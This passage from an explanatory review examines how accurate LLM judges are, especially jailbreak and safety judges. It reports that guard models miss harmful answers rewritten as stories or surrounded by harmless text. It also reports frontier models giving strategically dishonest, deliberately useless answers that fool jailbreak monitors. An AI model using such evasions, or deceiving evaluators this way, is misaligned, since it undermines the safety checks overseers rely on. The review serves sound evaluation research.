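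Changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers, JailJudge's AUROC (where 0.5 is random guessing) ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

### Judges that agree and are wrong

Combining the judges didn't solve the problem either. Averaging their scores produced no clear correlation with the human ratings. The researchers also measured how far the judges agreed on each answer, where p is the share that call it harmful:

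agreement = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With four judges, agreement is 1 for a unanimous verdict, about 0.19 for a three-to-one split and 0 for a tie. For several of the 100 requests, agreement was close to 1 but the judges were usually wrong.

The researchers collected 971 answers that at most one judge had labelled correctly and released them as JudgeStressTest, a test set for future judges. To check that these answers were hard for judges in general, they selected difficult answers using three judges and tested the fourth on them. When the other three were all wrong, the fourth judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. If the judges had been guessing independently, it would have stayed near 50%. The judges were making many of the same mistakes, and adding more judges of the same kind won't fix that.

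Their second dataset, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. Average accuracy on these was 70%, though some of the gain over the full set may be luck, because the researchers chose the requests using the same verdicts. A benchmark limited to easily judged harms also reveals little about a model's safety on other harms.

### Are the judges really no better than chance?

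The HarmBench classifier did much better in other tests. It scored 90% on 596 answers in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), 88% on 400 answers in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), and 83% on 100 answers in *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025).

The preliminary judge probably explains much of the difference. The researchers kept only the answers it had flagged. This removed the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge, and the only harmless answers left were ones that it had wrongly flagged. For example, suppose that 400 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and a judge flags 380 of them along with 1,344 of the 9,600 harmless ones. It judges about 86% of the answers correctly. A second judge that makes exactly the same mistakes will also be 86% accurate overall, but it will flag all 1,724 answers again, so it will score 50% on a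 sample of them that is half harmful and half harmless.

Judges can do better than chance even when refusals are left out. One of Mu's two datasets has 330 answers, none of them refusals and 22% of them successful jailbreaks. Most of the methods Mu tested used a version of Qwen 3.8 27B, a much newer model than the four Coin Flip judges. The best method, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the answer covers each. It got 95.2% right, while a method that asks for one overall verdict got 85.5%. Calling every answer harmless would score 78%. All the answers came from GPT-4o mini, which may also have made the task easier.

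The Coin Flip result therefore shows that four judges could barely separate real jailbreaks from false alarms among answers that another judge had flagged. It does not mean that judges get half of all attacked answers wrong. The result still matters, because researchers count flagged answers as successful attacks.

### How much does one flag prove?

The paper reports that people rated 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful (78%) and 5,205 harmless (22%). The percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of the total of 6,642. The counts look right, because the paper also reports fewer answers at higher harm ratings.

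Only 22% of the flagged answers were harmful. The labellers judged whether the model was willing to comply, not whether its answer was useful, so they could label malicious code harmful even if it would not run. Counting only useful answers as harmful would lower the figure further.

If a request draws one flagged answer, the chance that the attack really succeeded is then about 22%. With N flagged answers to the same request, the chance that at least one is harmful would be

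1 − (1 − 0.22)^N

if each flag were independent. For five flags this gives 71%. But the flags aren't independent, because they involve the same request, answering model and judge. If the judge mistakes one harmless answer for a harmful one, it may well make the same mistake with the next four. In the extreme case, all the flags are correct for 22% of requests and all are wrong for the other 78%. Five flags would then be no better than one, and the chance would still be 22%. The true figure probably lies somewhere between 22% and 71%, and it also varies with the attack and the model.

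Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers per request before counting a success. This should help most when the answers differ, though a person would still need to read some of them.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a study that reported 89% success for one attack and 31% for another. The first attack had 392 attempts at each request, while the second had a single final answer. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 392 harmless answers. The attack would appear to succeed on almost every request, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

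### Correcting attack success for precision

A judge's precision is the share of the answers it flags as harmful that really are harmful. Schwinn and colleagues multiply each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision on that attack's answers. This can change which attack looks strongest. An attack with 90% reported success and 20% precision drops to 18%, while one with 60% reported success and 50% precision drops to 30%.

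In the example the paper highlights, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one. This makes sense because it searches thousands of answers for the one a judge considers most harmful, so it also tends to find answers the judge wrongly flags. The correction treats every success as resting on a single flagged answer, so it may be too harsh when a request drew several.

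A bigger limitation is that multiplying by precision doesn't account for the harmful answers that a judge misses. Recall is the share of harmful answers that it flags. Gao's results show how much missed answers can matter. People considered about 45% of the 596 answers harmful, and the last two columns below follow from that share and the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported harmful rate | After correcting for precision |
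|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% | 3% |

The correction works for the HarmBench classifier, which misses few harmful answers. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the corrected rate is almost unchanged and still less than a fifth of the true one. A full correction needs both of the judge's error rates. The last three judges are small general-purpose models, and Gao didn't tune their prompts, so better wording might have raised their recall.

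Differences in a judge's errors can also make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models produce harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each:

| | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Reported attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

Model B appears 14 points less safe, although the only difference is in the judge's errors. They therefore recommend measuring a judge's error rates separately for each answering model and attack. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several messages, the agreement between GPT-4.1-mini as a judge and people (kappa) ranged from about 0 to 0.74 across five answering models.

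### Harmful answers in a different style

Eiras and colleagues measured how often four specialised judges missed harmful answers when the style changed but the content stayed the same. They used 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers. A language model rewrote each answer as a bulleted list, a news report or a story, and new human labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time. In another test, they added harmless text before and after the unchanged answer. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each judge missed.

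| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | Story | Harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard had the best accuracy on the original answers but missed every harmful answer once harmless text surrounded it. Chance could explain a difference of a few points on only 50 harmful answers, but not a failure on all of them. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose by 24 points for stories, or 12 answers. The added harmless text had little effect on it here, but its miss rate rose to 94% when Eiras and colleagues appended a much longer harmless passage.

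Style can affect a judge's verdicts even when nobody intends to mislead it. Many jailbreaks ask for a story or a historical account, so the answers come in that form. If a judge misses more harm in stories, attacks that use fiction will look weaker than they are, and models that tend to answer with stories will look safer than they are.

### Overconfident guard models

Many safety judges also report how confident they are. If a judge is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it rates as 90% likely to be harmful are harmful. A team could then accept the confident verdicts and send the uncertain ones to human reviewers.

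A judge's confidence can't be used to catch its errors if it is confident when it is wrong. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. Guard models are trained to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. The ones tested tended to be overconfident, and their confidence was especially unreliable under jailbreak attacks. Their reliability also depended on which model had written the answer.

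Temperature scaling and contextual calibration both helped. Temperature scaling divides the judge's raw scores by a constant chosen on labelled examples. For instance, dividing a score of 4 by 2 lowers the stated probability of harm from 98% to 88%. Contextual calibration estimates the judge's bias towards one label from inputs with no real content, then subtracts it. This is useful when no labelled examples are available.

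Temperature scaling makes the stated probabilities more accurate but keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't improve JailJudge's AUROC of 0.48 on one attack. The right temperature may also change with the attack, so one chosen on ordinary answers might not suit attacked ones.

### Newer general-purpose judges

Some recent studies have used general-purpose models as judges, with better results. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tested attacks on leading models. GPT-5.4-mini scored each answer on compliance, relevance to the request, and how much of a list of harmful details it contained. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if all three scores were high enough.

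On 600 answers, these verdicts matched human labels 89.0% of the time. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks. Of the 196 answers it flagged, 188 were real jailbreaks, a precision of 96%. The preliminary judge in the Coin Flip study had a precision of 22%, but the judges, attacks and answering models all differed between the two studies, so the improvement can't be attributed to the newer judge alone.

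The 89.0% figure is slightly inflated. The researchers had people recheck only the 84 answers on which the judge and the first label disagreed, which could only raise agreement from the original 86.0%. The sample also contained far more flagged answers than a typical test would. For the two models that were easier to attack, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 58 of the 206 unflagged answers (28%) were jailbreaks, so the judge could miss more than 23.6% of jailbreaks in a run where most answers go unflagged. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more successful attacks than they report.

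*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) also reports good agreement between a general-purpose judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a human annotator. Their kappa was 0.86 on whether 185 answers, written in English, Chinese or a mixture of the two, gave harmful help. The study had only one annotator, so it provides no measure of how often two people would agree.

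Smaller general-purpose judges can still fail badly. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) combined 100 harmful requests with nine types of attack and collected 900 answers each from Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. Eight judges labelled every answer as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. The table shows the share of answers they labelled as compliance.

| Judge | Answers from Qwen 2.5 7B | Answers from Gemma 3 12B |
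|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |

People labelled samples of about 90 to 100 answers from each model, which gave estimates of 27.1% and 28.2%. The margins of error are roughly 11 and 15 points, so the estimates can't show which of the larger judges is best, but they do suggest that the smallest judges greatly underestimated the harm.

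Llama 3.1 8B agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 78% of Gemma's answers, even though it never labelled any of them as compliance. Agreement was high because most of the answers were refusals. Counting how often a judge uses each label would reveal that it never uses one of them, and this takes little work and no human labels.

The small judges mostly labelled harmful answers as evasions, especially when the answer took the form of fiction or history. The rubric listed retreating into fiction without harmful detail as an example of evasion, and these judges seem to have responded to the fiction but not to the condition about harmful detail. Gemini labelled 26 of Qwen's answers to fictional requests as compliance. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B gave none of the 26 that label, while gpt-oss-20b gave it to all of them. Bin Safi didn't test a yes-or-no rubric, which would have removed evasion as a middle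 option.

Other language-model judges tend to make the opposite mistake and call safe answers unsafe, as Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. Across eight open models, the unsafe rate in their benchmark rose from 11.1% without attacks to 18.7% with them. False alarms account for some of this 7.6-point rise if the judges raise them more often on attacked answers, but not if they raise them equally often in both conditions.

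### What counts as harmful?

Some disagreements come from the definition of harm, but the wording of the judge's prompt can also change the results. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to the plain HarmBench requests using 12 prompts that defined harm the same way but were worded differently. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt.

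Most of this variation came from copyright, where the rate across all models moved by 39.6 points. In every other category, it moved by at most 5.4 points. It is often debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so small changes in the prompt's wording may decide the verdict. Zhang had no human labels, so the results show that the prompts disagreed but not which one was right.

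Giving a judge a new definition of safety may not be enough to change its verdicts. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges modified safety policies, including one that treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On a multilingual set of user requests, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did. Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with the numbers 1 and 2 more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed. The judges could apparently follow the policies but tended to apply their usual definition of safety. A judge may therefore disagree with human labels because the people followed a different policy.

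An answer can also sound harmful but be useless to an attacker. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found that some leading models respond to harmful requests this way. A model might give confident instructions for opening a lock but name a tool that can't work. These answers fooled every output-only jailbreak monitor the researchers tested.

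Whether such an answer counts as a successful attack depends on what the test measures. Under the Coin Flip labelling rule, people would probably call it harmful because the model appears to comply. If the test measures whether the answer would help an attacker, calling it harmful is a false positive, and a judge may need expert knowledge to detect the error. Timm and colleagues required specific, actionable guidance, but they didn't check whether the guidance was correct either.

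Panfilov and colleagues reliably detected the false answers with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal numbers. The probes require access to the answering model's internals, which outside testers usually have only for open models.

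## How much accuracy do judges lose in new fields, languages and tasks?

Even without an attack, a judge may be given texts unlike those in its validation data, because a team uses it in a new field, in another language or on much longer texts. Accuracy often falls in these cases. The judge may handle the new material badly because it is unfamiliar, which is the effect of distribution shift itself. The material may also be harder for any grader, or the experts who label it may disagree so much that no judge could match them all.

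Comparing the judge with people or a stronger judge helps to tell these causes apart. If they lose just as much accuracy as the original judge on the new material, the material is probably harder. If two experts agree with each other no more often than the judge agrees with them, the labels may be the main problem.

### Judges trained for grading

In 2023, several groups trained small open models to grade, because GPT-4 was closed and users had to pay for each request. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four of these judges on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to score one answer, and Auto-J to do both. The first three columns show agreement with the reference verdicts, and the last shows correlation with the reference scores. Each judge's result on its own test is in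 bold.

| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | **82.4%** | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | **69.0%** | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | **53.6%** | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | **0.86** |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

JudgeLM scored 82% on its own test but 45% on Auto-J's. Much of that drop comes from Auto-J's test being harder, since GPT-4 also fell from 84% to 57%. JudgeLM trailed GPT-4 by about 2 points on its own test, 8 on PandaLM's and 12 on Auto-J's. By this measure, the shift itself lowered JudgeLM's score by roughly 6 to 10 points. Auto-J lost at most about 3 points by the same measure, and it beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. Auto-J was a larger model and had learned both forms of grading, either of which may have helped.

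Prometheus did so badly at comparing answers mainly because it had never learned that format. When the researchers had it score each answer separately and then compared the scores, its result on the JudgeLM test rose from 25% to 54%.

Huang and colleagues argue that training turned these judges into task-specific classifiers, which learn to sort one kind of input and lose the ability to follow other instructions. As evidence, they trained DeBERTa, a model that outputs only a label, on the same data. It scored 81.3% on the JudgeLM test and 72.3% on PandaLM's, almost the same as a judge that generates text (82.4% and 72.4%). The two did not match on Auto-J's test, where DeBERTa scored 31.7% and the text-generating judge scored 47.6%.

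Tests of the judges with new instructions give the argument mixed support. Replacing Auto-J's original prompt with one specifically about made-up content barely changed its accuracy on questions and answers (58.3% against 59.6%). But on SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, a prompt about safety raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so Auto-J apparently still responded to some of its instructions.

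The four judges were also easily misled by polished wrong answers. On LLMBar's Neighbor pairs, which contain such answers, they chose correctly only 17% to 23% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4.

### New answering models and new questions

A trained judge can also become outdated, because the models it grades keep changing. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters as judges. They trained some versions on answers from older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and others on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and a judge got credit only if it chose the right answer in both orders.

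Every judge trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, but nearly all the judges trained on newer answers did better on newer answers than on older ones. The drop is therefore unlikely to be explained entirely by stronger models making subtler mistakes, which would be harder for any judge to spot. Both test sets also used the same questions.

Retraining on newer answers always helped. The gain depended on the training method and reached 7.6 points for the largest judge, Mistral 24B. Retrained judges did about as well on older answers as the judges they replaced. The pattern was similar on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 fields, but the drop on newer answers was smaller.

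The researchers then compared the judges' accuracy on questions seen in training with their accuracy on new ones, using fresh answers for both. Nearly all the judges did worse on the new questions. The drop may reflect memory rather than a loss of grading skill, because a judge that has seen many answers to a maths problem, each with the correct verdict, may remember the solution. On a new problem it has to work out which answer is right. The score on new questions is therefore a fairer estimate of how the judge will do in use, and a team that validates a judge on its training questions will overestimate its accuracy.

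### Medicine

Much of the evidence from medicine is favourable. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. In the studies that compared judges with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks. These results may somewhat overstate how reliable judges are, because a team that finds a judge unreliable may change it before publishing or never publish.

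One of the better results comes from *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, in which OpenAI's o3-mini graded summaries of patients' records. Its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with those of human graders, where 1 means perfect agreement, and its median score matched theirs. The model and the graders used a rubric that researchers had already validated with people, which probably made agreement easier. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) also reports close agreement between its judge and physicians on AI answers to patients' questions about medical procedures.

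A study in Rwanda had much worse results. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had five judges and six clinicians rate answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. Some answers came from language models and others from clinicians. The raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as whether it left out important information or understood the local context.

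A judge matched the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score had at least a 95% probability of being within 0.2 points of theirs. The last column shows how much further each judge's scores were from the clinicians' in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, than in English.

| Judge | Criteria matched, of 11 | Main direction of error | Extra gap in Kinyarwanda (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
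| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 | Mixed | +0.05 |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed | +0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Too harsh on 8 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Too lenient on 8 | +0.10 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed | −0.13 |

(The paper's discussion gives GPT-5 one match instead of two.)

A criterion can count as unmatched because the evidence was inconclusive, so Claude was not necessarily wrong on the other seven. A match concerns only average scores, so a judge could match the clinicians' average while disagreeing with them about which answers were good.

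Agreement on individual answers was low even among the clinicians. Pairs of clinicians had an average kappa of 0.32, compared with 0.22 for a clinician and a judge, so most of the shortfall from perfect agreement was also present between experts. But the clinicians' disagreement doesn't easily explain why GPT-5 was too harsh and Gemini too lenient on most criteria, because random disagreement would tend to average out.

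The clinicians were much more likely to rate an answer highly if another clinician had written it. This may reflect real quality, such as better knowledge of local clinics, or just a familiar style. Claude and Gemini favoured longer answers far more than the clinicians did.

The judges did worst on demographic bias. Nearly all of them gave every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians disagreed about which answers were biased. The judges may have missed real bias that requires local knowledge to recognise. But if the clinicians understood the criterion differently from one another, it would be a poor test of any judge.

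The low agreement in the Rwandan study could reflect its setting or its rubric, and the study can't separate the two because it had no matching set of questions from another country. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria in HealthBench's own validation, but those graders judged whether an answer met a specific requirement. Graders in the Rwandan study scored a broad quality from 1 to 5, and two careful graders can easily differ on whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4.

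### Law

Broad grading also caused problems in a Polish legal exam. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish open model, on the exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment on a practical case.

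The models did well enough on the multiple-choice part, but none passed the written part. When language models graded the written judgments, their marks often differed from those of the official examiners.

This is weak evidence about how much accuracy judges lose in law. Only three models took the exam, so there were few judgments to grade. The task combined the Polish language, a specialised area of law and a long argument, any of which could have caused the disagreement. The official marks came from one committee, so they don't show how much a second committee's marks would have differed.

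More specific criteria may help, since a newer judge agreed with legal experts on about four in five of LexRubric's yes-or-no criteria.

### Languages

The Rwandan study suggests that changing the language has a modest effect. Four of the five judges gave scores further from the clinicians' scores in Kinyarwanda, but the gap grew by at most about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Gemini's increase could be due to chance, and GPT-OSS's scores were closer to the clinicians' in Kinyarwanda.

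Translation complicates the comparison. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* describes how the clinicians' ratings were collected. The clinicians rated 416 cases in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda, and some of the answers had been machine-translated from one language to the other. An awkward translation could lower the clinicians' scores, the judge's scores or both, even if the judge understood Kinyarwanda well.

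The Russian benchmark *RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues, 2026) shows how judges can distort a comparison between languages even when they make few errors. It tests whether AI assistants remember facts from long conversations, using 1,543 questions in Russian and their English translations. POLLUX, a judge trained for Russian, compared the Russian answers with reference answers, and DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose reasoning model, did the same for the English ones.

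A linguist then examined the cases where a judge's label differed from a human one. POLLUX had 77 such cases (5.0% of questions) and DeepSeek-R1 had 96 (6.2%). Some of these errors didn't affect the score, because the judges used four labels that the researchers later reduced to correct or incorrect. The table shows the errors that did affect the score.

| Judge | Good answers marked incorrect | Bad answers marked correct | Net effect on score (points) |
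|---|---|---|---|
| POLLUX, Russian | 37 | 21 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, English | 11 | 36 | +1.6 |

Together, these errors would make an assistant appear about 2.7 points better in English than in Russian. GPT-4.1-mini, given the full conversations, scored 62.9% in English and 60.1% in Russian. If the judges made similar errors on its answers, those errors could account for nearly all of that gap.

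The judge changed along with the language, so this doesn't show that judges are stricter in Russian. Shevtsova and colleagues acknowledge this and say they found no single judge with comparable evidence of agreement with humans in both languages. Running DeepSeek-R1 on the Russian answers as well would have helped separate the two effects.

### Different types of criterion

Even in ordinary English chat, accuracy depends on what the judge has to check. In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,486 cases in which a judge must decide whether an answer meets one criterion. They first had four judges grade whole checklists and discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The same judges then graded the remaining criteria one at a time. Cases on which they now agreed went into an easy set. When they still disagreed, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed their reasons, and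 the case went into a hard set if those two models reached the same verdict.

GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84% on the easy set and 56% on the hard one, where guessing would give 50%. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also got 56%, GPT-5.1 got 72%, Gemini 3 Pro 83% and o3 85%.

Some of this drop occurs because the researchers chose the hard cases for disagreement among judges. The labels are also uncertain. Two people who checked a sample of 160 cases from both sets agreed with 85% of the labels. If the hard labels are no more accurate than that, even a perfect judge would score about 85%. o3 also helped to set the labels, so its high score partly reflects agreement with itself.

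The results by type of criterion cover both sets and show plain accuracy:

| The answer must ... | Qwen 3 235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include certain content | 77.1% | 86.8% | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| Leave certain content out | 80.4% | 87.8% | 71.4% | 83.9% |
| Put things in a set order | 80.0% | 94.7% | 61.3% | 89.3% |
| Follow a format | 75.9% | 86.1% | 66.8% | 84.9% |
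| Meet a standard of quality | 74.8% | 83.2% | 72.5% | 75.2% |
| Complete the task | 73.5% | 86.6% | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| Keep to a role | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.0% | 77.6% |
| All types | 77.5% | 86.2% | 71.2% | 81.4% |

The choice of judge mattered more than the type of criterion. GPT-4o did worst on the order of items, while gpt-oss-120b and o3-mini did best on it. o3-mini did better on format than overall, although the paper describes format as difficult for every judge. Standards of quality and roles were harder than average for three of the four judges, perhaps because people also disagree about what these criteria require.

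Judges were about as accurate on criteria that forbid something as on criteria that require something. This is mildly reassuring given the problems with negation described earlier, but a judge can miss faults and still have high accuracy when few answers contain the forbidden content.

GPT-4.1 was also more accurate when it graded one criterion at a time than when it graded the whole checklist at once. Its balanced accuracy was 82% compared with 70% when it wrote out its reasoning, and 75% compared with 63% when it didn't. In a separate test, three judges graded the same model's answers. When they graded whole checklists without reasoning, the share of criteria they marked as met ranged from 55% to 80%. When they graded one criterion at a time with reasoning, the range narrowed to 62% to 74%.

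### Long agent transcripts

An AI agent uses tools and takes many steps, so a judge may have to read a long record of its work. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges on 1,615 criteria for research reports and 843 for coding transcripts. The reports averaged about 7,000 tokens and the transcripts about 49,000.

In an example based on a real case, a hidden rule tells a coding agent never to reveal secret keys or mention the rule itself. When a user asks for a key, the agent refuses but quotes the rule in its explanation. The judge is supposed to check that the agent did not reveal its hidden instructions, but it passes the agent for keeping the key secret.

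The table shows balanced accuracy for some of the judges and for the human annotators.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding transcripts | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% | −4.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% | −8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% | −6.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% | −2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 89.3% | 70.8% | −18.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% | −11.8 |
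| Qwen 3.5 9B | 88.1% | 71.6% | −16.5 |

People also did worse on the transcripts, so part of the drop comes from a harder task. GPT-5.4 lost less than people did, while the smaller open judges lost three to five times as much. Qwen 3.5 35B was only 2 points behind GPT-5.4 on research reports but almost 19 points behind on transcripts. A team that validated Qwen on reports would see little sign of the larger gap on transcripts.

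The human figures are probably a little too high, because the annotators' own labels helped determine the final labels. The researchers also removed ambiguous criteria, about 6% of the original pool, so humans and models would probably both be less accurate on an unfiltered rubric.

Length may not be the only cause. Coding transcripts also contain failed attempts and later repairs, and the judge has to determine which actions count. Grading several criteria in one request made little difference for reports, but on transcripts every judge tested did worse, often by 10 points or more, when a request contained four or five criteria. This fits the idea that judges have trouble finding evidence scattered through a long record.

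A judge's typical errors can change with the task too. GPT-5.4 was often too strict on coding transcripts, treating optional steps as required. It tended to be too lenient on research reports, accepting partial evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 did roughly the opposite. A correction based on one task could therefore worsen results on another.

### Faults that span several turns

Some faults are visible only when a reader compares different parts of a conversation. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one test conversation, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy, and then tells the assistant to confirm the order anyway. The assistant's last reply may look fine on its own, so a judge has to connect the allergy with the drinks already in the cart to recognise the danger.

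The paper reports that the assistant's automatic quality check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch of conversations and none of 23 defects in a larger batch. It says this judge was better at catching faults within one turn, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language, than faults that spanned several turns.

However, the quality check never used the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. The figures for missed problems therefore reflect a flaw in how the check was set up and don't measure how many problems the judge overlooked.

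In its notes, however, the judge reported a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes concerned the cart or order confirmation. Its rubric had only three categories (the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation), and the judge filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. Of the 30 recurring problems that people had found, 15 were in areas the rubric didn't cover, such as keeping track of the cart or handling allergies.

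Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the faults but the rubric had no categories for them. The missing categories are a clear defect in the rubric, but the judge's notes don't prove that it detected real faults. The researchers sorted the notes by keyword and don't report checking them against human labels. Two annotators who independently read 80 conversations found defects in 15 (19%) and 9 (11%) of them, while the judge reported a suspected bug in 57% of its conversations. If the two samples were similar, either many of the notes were false alarms or the annotators missed many defects.

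The evidence that judges struggle with faults across turns is also thin. The paper rates detection of each kind of fault as "medium", "low" or close to none, but gives no detection rate for the judge itself. In RubricEval, judges did not generally do worse on conversations with several turns. On the hard set, Gemini 3 Pro scored 88% on these conversations and 82% on single instructions with several constraints. The conversations may have been easier to follow, though, because they had no shopping cart to track.

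Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and regrading a labelled set of conversations. They expect this to correct how the judge labels faults it already notices, but to help little with faults it can catch only by tracking the cart across turns. An easier first step would be to have people label the 220 conversations and compare their labels with the judge's existing notes, which would show how many of the suspected bugs were real and how many real ones the judge missed.

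## Do stronger models, panels or better prompts remove the errors?

A team can add a missing category to its rubric, but most of the failures described so far have no fix that simple. Teams usually try a better prompt, a reference answer, a panel of judges, or a stronger model.

### Better prompts

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, including a simple prompt as the baseline. The best one on MT-Bench works in three steps:

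1. The judge scores both answers on a rubric, reasons step by step, and then chooses A, B or a tie.
2. It does the same again with the answers in the opposite order.
3. If the two verdicts agree, that is the result. If they differ, the result is a tie.

The table shows how often the verdict matched the human label on 400 pairs, with ties as a third possible label.

| Judge | Simple prompt | Both orders | Reasoning first | All three steps |
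|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The gains came from different steps in different models. People called 24% of the pairs ties, but Gemini 2.5 Flash with the simple prompt called only 4% ties. Judging each pair in both orders raised that share and produced 4.7 points of the model's 7.5-point gain. Claude Sonnet 4 already called ties as often as people did, though evidently on the wrong pairs, and reasoning before judging produced about 7 points of its 11.5-point gain. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed, but the study was too small to detect gains of less than about 4 points.

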